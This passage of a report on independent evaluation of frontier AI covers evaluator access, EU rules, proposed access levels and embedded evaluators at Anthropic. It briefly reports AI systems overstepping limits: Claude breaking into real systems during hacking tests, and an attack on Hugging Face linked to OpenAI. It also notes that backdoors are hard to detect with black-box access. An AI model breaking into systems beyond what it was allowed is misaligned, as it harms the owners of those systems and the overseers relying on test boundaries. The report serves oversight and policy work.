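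Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment for their tests if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments and developers adopt targeted versions that protect only auditors who follow established good practice, leaving careless or malicious testers liable. Such protection would remove one of the main risks of unannounced testing, but it would not raise a rate limit or restore a feature that the developer has withdrawn.

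A protected account still leaves the evaluator dependent on the company that provides it. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, money and model access it needs. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those with that authority but not that control achieved at most partial independence. In a joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers created tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record does not show that Kenya ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that work.

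Adan and colleagues count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR's investigation at OpenAI had the same weakness. METR took no payment, but it could hardly have done the analysis in the time it had without the $400,000 in credits from OpenAI.

### European rules and three levels of access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents do not settle whether it complies, or to investigate risks on a large scale. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article does not give the same right to researchers or non-profits acting on their own.

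The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas evaluators had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Code describes appropriate access as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not define what each means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three corresponding access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

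| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries before release, raw reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, main topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling, responses of the filters | Settings used in the product, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
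| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Even the lowest level goes well beyond an ordinary API, which gives customers the finished product with its filters on. But AL2 includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which OpenAI's customers once had. The precedents Charnock and colleagues cite for both date from 2023. Since then, OpenAI has begun closing its fine-tuning service and stopped returning log-probabilities from its strongest models. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, so an evaluator could reasonably ask for these features under a confidentiality agreement.

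More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. With log-probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise estimate, which helps when time is short. Documents help less on a short deadline because there is little time to read them. Some gaps remain no matter what other access the evaluator has. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to be very hard to detect with black-box access, even for someone who has the full training data.

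One drawback of a longer evaluation before release is that the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 days. The evaluators would then have tested a different version from the one customers get, and would need time to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about what companies provide. In January 2026 they knew of no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the pace of research there rather than testing a model before its release.

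### Government testers and embedded evaluators in the United States

In the United States, deep access has depended mostly on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, and the UK institute have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Both companies have also given the two institutes several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. With that information, a tester can target the weakest part of a safeguard instead of guessing where it is from the model's refusals.

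State law did not require OpenAI to account for the attack on Hugging Face, so the outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack did not meet that definition.

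In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether their company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

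Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

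METR's later work at Anthropic addresses only part of this criticism. METR published a finding that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold, which suggests that close ties did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with the company. But it did so on terms that let Anthropic withhold most of the best evidence and did not give METR the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

Outside evaluators can also uncover problems just by asking for records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to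 about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An auditor with only an API could not have found the fourth incident, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records of its own tests.
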